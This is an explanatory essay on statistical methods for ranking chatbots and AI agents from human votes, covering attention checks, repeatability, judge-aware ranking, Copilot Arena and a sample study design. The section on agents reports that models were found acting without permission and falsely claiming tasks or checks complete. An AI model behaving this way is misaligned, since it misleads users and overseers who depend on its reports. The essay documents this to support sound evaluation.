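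One of each worker's six conversations was with a decoy chatbot, which gave random replies from a collection of dialogues, with some words replaced, regardless of what the worker wrote. If a worker didn't rate the decoy significantly lower than the other five chatbots, the researchers discarded all of that worker's ratings. This removed 31% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The check catches people who click at random and people who give every chatbot high marks. The second group would pass a check that used only good conversations. Workers can pass without agreeing with anyone else, so the check doesn't exclude people for having unusual taste.

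The researchers also corrected for harsh and generous raters:

standard score = (rating − the worker's average rating) / standard deviation of the worker's ratings

If one worker gives three chatbots 60, 70 and 80 and another gives them 20, 50 and 80, the correction turns both sets of ratings into −1, 0 and 1. It works best when everyone rates the same chatbots. Here each worker rated only five of the ten, so a worker who happened to get the best five had a high average, and the corrected ratings for those chatbots were too low. Random assignment spreads this error over all the chatbots.

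The overall scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. Of the seven qualities, only the robotic quality of the chatbots had a much lower correlation, at 0.646. High correlations were easier to get because the chatbots formed two clusters. In the first run, six scored between 0.17 and 0.53 and the other four between −0.24 and −0.09, so the scores from any study that separated these clusters would have correlated highly with them. In a third run, the researchers gave workers a topic instead of letting them choose one. The scores had a correlation of 0.984 with those from the first run, but seven of the ten chatbots changed rank, none by more than two places.

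The two main runs also gave the same result on whether the difference was significant for 82% of the 45 pairs of chatbots. The different results for the other eight or so pairs are not a sign of a bad study. If a study and an exact repeat each have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, both will detect it 64% of the time, and only one will detect it 32% of the time. Comparing the size of the difference in the two studies is better than counting how often both were significant.

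### Experts who disagree, and a ranking that holds

Researchers can check whether a ranking is repeatable without running a second study by recalculating it from half of the judges. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare research proposals written by 24 AI systems. Each expert saw two proposals based on the same published papers, without the systems' names, and chose the one they would rather spend time developing. When several experts judged the same pair, two of them agreed only 56.8% of the time. But rankings recalculated from a random half of the experts had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking over 200 draws.

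Both figures can be true because disagreements about single pairs largely average out, while the differences between systems remain. Suppose one system's proposals are better, and each expert prefers them 65% of the time. Two experts will agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of pairs. Over 500 verdicts, the better system will win 325 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so it will almost certainly finish ahead. The systems in the study had roughly 430 to 640 battles each, and their scores ranged from 675 to 1,294. Because the scores were so far apart, half of the votes were enough to put the systems in nearly the right order.

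The 0.980 is higher than a real repeat would give, because the half-panel's votes are also part of the full ranking. If the two halves have independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them is:

correlation between separate halves = 2 × 0.980² − 1 = 0.92

By the same reasoning, a panel of 105 new experts would produce a ranking that correlates at about 0.96 with the original. That is still high, but some models could change places. Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were half a point apart, so which of them ranked third was a matter of luck.

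The paper also gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the experts, which seems too high. With 56.8% agreement and only 11% of verdicts being ties, alpha would be about 0.4 at most. Either the 0.61 or the 56.8% is probably wrong or measures something different.

Adjusting the analysis for proposal length changed the ranking more than removing half the experts did. The adjusted ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.84. In battles between systems with similar scores, the experts had preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. A new panel with the same preference for detail would reproduce the original ranking, but this would not show whether the longer proposals were better.

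### Should some raters count for more?

The Bradley–Terry method treats all raters alike. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, propose a method that also estimates how each rater judges:

log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = sensitivity × (A's consensus score − B's) + (the rater's own taste for A − their taste for B)

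Sensitivity measures how strongly a rater follows the consensus, and its average across all raters is 1. If A's consensus score is one unit higher than B's, a rater with a sensitivity of 1 and no special taste picks A 73% of the time. That rises to 88% at a sensitivity of 2 and falls to 52% at 0.1. The taste term covers consistent preferences that sensitivity can't explain, such as favoring short answers.

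Estimating each rater's sensitivity helps when raters differ mainly in how carefully they vote. Someone who clicks at random gets a sensitivity near zero, so their votes hardly affect the scores. But if raters want different things and the method adjusts only for sensitivity, the scores can fail to reflect a minority's preferences. Suppose 70 raters like long answers and 30 like short ones. The chatbot with long answers scores higher overall, and the 30 keep voting against it. Their estimated sensitivity may become negative, and the method will then count their votes for short answers as evidence for long ones.

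The taste term prevents that error by recording the minority's preference separately, but it doesn't give the minority more influence on the consensus. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an expert programmer and two general raters compare a correct but terse answer with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert picks the correct answer 62% of the time, and the other two each pick it 15% of the time. If all three cast equal numbers of votes, the correct answer gets 31% of them, and collecting more votes makes it more certain to lose. The new method also ranks the buggy answer first in the consensus, but it shows that the expert disagrees, so someone still has to decide whose verdict matters for code.

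In a test with artificial data, six judges were reliable on mathematics and three on coding, and each judged almost at random outside their own subject. The new method recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for the version with sensitivity alone and none for Bradley–Terry scores. The new method was much weaker against an organised attack. Yu and colleagues added a judge who always favoured certain models and cast about as many votes as all the others combined. On their Arena data, the new method's rankings before and after the attack had a correlation of only 0.17, though the correlation for Bradley–Terry was even lower, at 0.03.

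Those Arena results don't show how well the method would work with the site's visitors, because the judge that Yu and colleagues single out there, GLM-4.5-Air, is a language model. Such a judge can compare thousands of pairs, while Arena's early visitors averaged fewer than three votes each. In its main form, the method needs enough comparisons from every judge to connect all the models, so with 24 models each judge must make at least 23 comparisons.

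The method also needs at least three models to separate sensitivity from taste. With only two, a rater who usually picks B might be careful and like B's style, or might be trying to help B's maker, and the votes would look the same. A study of two assistants therefore needs a separate check that people read the answers, such as the decoy, instead of a score for how often they agree with the majority.

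### Votes cast while people work

A repeatable study can still use tasks that nobody needs done. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by collecting votes inside a code editor while programmers worked on their own projects. An add-on showed them two code suggestions from different models, one above the other. Programmers pressed Tab to accept the upper suggestion or Shift+Tab to accept the lower, and the add-on counted the choice as a vote. If they wanted neither, they kept typing.

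The add-on showed the two suggestions in random order and only once both were ready, so neither position nor speed could favour a model. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. People voted less often when they had to wait longer, so the researchers paired fast models more often, which cut the typical wait from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds.

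The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with Arena's coding ranking and at most 0.10 with three standard coding tests. The researchers attribute the differences to the more realistic tasks in their study. Most of their users' requests were for code to fill a gap in an existing program, while only 2.6% of Arena's coding prompts were of that kind.

Ten models are too few to be sure of this explanation. Even a correlation of 0.62 isn't statistically significant with so few, and the true value behind the correlation of 0.10 could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.69. Five of the models were also similar in strength, so chance could easily change their order. Splitting the users into two random halves and comparing the rankings from each would show how repeatable this ranking is. If the two rankings matched poorly, we could learn little about the tasks from a poor match with other tests.

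The votes also depended on more than the models. Many chatbots were bad at filling gaps in code, often because they repeated what was already there, so the researchers wrote special instructions and removed the repeated parts. On a standard test, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 7% to 49%. A company with different instructions might get a different ranking from the same models. Accepting code for one's own program is a more serious choice than voting on a test site, but the typical user made it within seven seconds, before finding out whether the code worked.

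### Measuring what agents do

In June 2026, Arena began to rank AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search, without asking people to compare two answers. It runs a continuous A/B test, assigning a random model to each session and recording what happens. The first version combined five measures. By November, Arena was averaging four, with equal weight:

| Measure | What counts in a model's favour |
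|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on a task is an approval |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The user has to correct the model less often, and accepts its fixes |
| Bash reliability | Few of the model's computer commands fail through its own mistakes |

The first two measures depend on which users press a button or comment, so even with random assignment they share the weaknesses of other in-product feedback. The last needs no response from the user.

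In October 2026, Arena added a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions. It records three kinds of failure: acting without permission, attributing to the user something that the evidence contradicts, and saying that a task is complete when it isn't. Some models claimed to have performed checks when they hadn't. Votes would often not reflect this, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to mark the answer down. In July, Arena also introduced a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

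These measures can change even when the models don't. Until September 30, steerability measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after a correction. Suppose model X needs correcting on 40 of 100 tasks and fixes 36, while model Y needs correcting on five and fixes four. X would have scored 90% and Y 80%, although X left four tasks wrong and Y only one. Arena changed the measure for this reason, and in October it also changed the measure for failed commands. It promised to recalculate old scores. Without that recalculation, a model's results from August and November aren't comparable.

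A language model now judges whether a failed command was the agent's fault, because simple rules had counted some correct tests as failures. Arena reported in September that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. A judge may be fairer about failed commands than about preferences, but having people check a sample of its decisions for each model would be sensible.

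Two other details make the scores harder to repeat. Each score compares a model with the average, so it falls when stronger models are added. Arena may also switch models in the middle of a session if the first seems likely to fail. If it then counted the whole session for the first model, that model would get credit for the second model's work.

### A design for comparing two assistants

Suppose a university wants to buy one of two assistants, A and B, for its students and staff. It asks 300 people to do six of their own tasks each with both assistants. The table gives the main choices in the design and the error that each one prevents:

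| Choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the main question, the smallest lead that matters and the rules for excluding people in advance | Choosing whichever analysis gives the nicest result |
| Ask "Which answer would you rather use for this task?", then whether each is good enough | Mistaking the less bad answer for a good one |
| Invite a random sample of students and staff, and pay them | Hearing mainly from AI enthusiasts |
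| Have everyone judge the same number of tasks | Letting a few keen people decide the result |
| Use tasks that people have to do that week | Testing puzzles and jokes instead of real needs |
| Send the same messages to both assistants and hide their names | Rewarding a reputation |
| Put the answers on random sides and show both when they are complete | Rewarding a position or speed |
| Test fixed versions of both assistants in the same weeks | Mistaking an update or a change in users for a difference in quality |
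| Add saved pairs that many people judge, some of them twice | Mistaking arbitrary choices for differences in taste |
| Report results for groups named in advance | Hiding a group that the winner serves badly |
| Have specialists check a sample of the answers | Rewarding convincing mistakes |

The number of people needed depends on the smallest lead that matters. The university decides that A, which costs more, must win at least 55% of decisive votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size, it needs 784 decisive votes, or about 1,225 votes in total if ties and "both are bad" are as common as on Arena. Votes from the same person are somewhat alike. If each person votes six times and the correlation between their votes is 0.04, the total rises to 1,470 votes, which requires 245 people. Inviting 300 allows for some to drop out or fail the attention check.

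Using many different tasks matters even more than using many people. The university wants to know which assistant will do better on future tasks, so its tasks are a sample, just as its participants are. The analysis has to treat both as random:

variance of A's win rate = variance between people / number of people + variance between tasks / number of tasks + remaining variance / number of votes

Suppose every vote picks a winner, and A's chance of winning varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people and 20 points between tasks. The variances are then 0.01 and 0.04, which leaves 0.20 for everything else. Here are two ways to use 300 people:

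| Design | Votes | Standard error if the analysis ignores people and tasks | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges the same 10 tasks | 3,000 | 0.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Everyone brings 6 tasks of their own | 1,800 | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |

The first design has more votes but is about five times less precise, because ten tasks could easily favour one assistant by chance. If researchers treat its 3,000 votes as independent, they will report a tiny margin of error, and a second study with ten new tasks may well contradict them. In the second design, each task belongs to one person, so a bootstrap that resamples people and keeps each person's votes together accounts for variation across both people and tasks. When people share tasks, researchers need a regression with a separate random effect for each person and each task.

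The saved pairs don't count towards the main result. In one, an assistant's answer belongs to an unrelated question, and the university excludes people who prefer that answer. The university shows people the other pairs again two weeks later with the sides swapped. If people repeat their own choices much more often than they agree with one another, their tastes differ, and the university should look more closely at who prefers which assistant.

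Suppose 200 of the participants are students and 100 are staff, and A wins 57% of the students' decisive votes and 49% of the staff's. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 7 points, so this 8-point gap is probably real, but a 4-point gap could easily be chance. If staff are only a fifth of the university, the sample contains too many of them. Counting every vote equally gives A 54.3%, just below the required 55%, while weighting the groups by their real size gives 55.4%. The university should therefore choose the weights before it sees the votes, and treat a result this close to 55% as undecided.

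For the correctness check, the university draws 200 tasks with answers that someone can verify. Two specialists in each subject check both assistants' answers to each task for serious errors, without seeing the votes or the assistants' names. Suppose they find errors in 24 of A's answers and 12 of B's, including eight tasks on which both were wrong. A alone was then wrong on 16 tasks and B alone on four. If the assistants were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one study in 80. The university should decide beforehand how many extra errors would outweigh a lead in votes. It can also ask participants a week later whether they used the answer and whether it worked, to catch problems that neither they nor the specialists noticed at first.

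A repeat next term should use 300 new people, with new tasks but the same versions of the assistants. Each study would estimate A's win rate to within about 3 points, so the difference between the two studies would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Results of 56% and then 52% would be consistent, even though only the first differs significantly from 50%. A fall from 57% to 49% would suggest that the users or their tasks had changed, or that the first study had missed a source of error.
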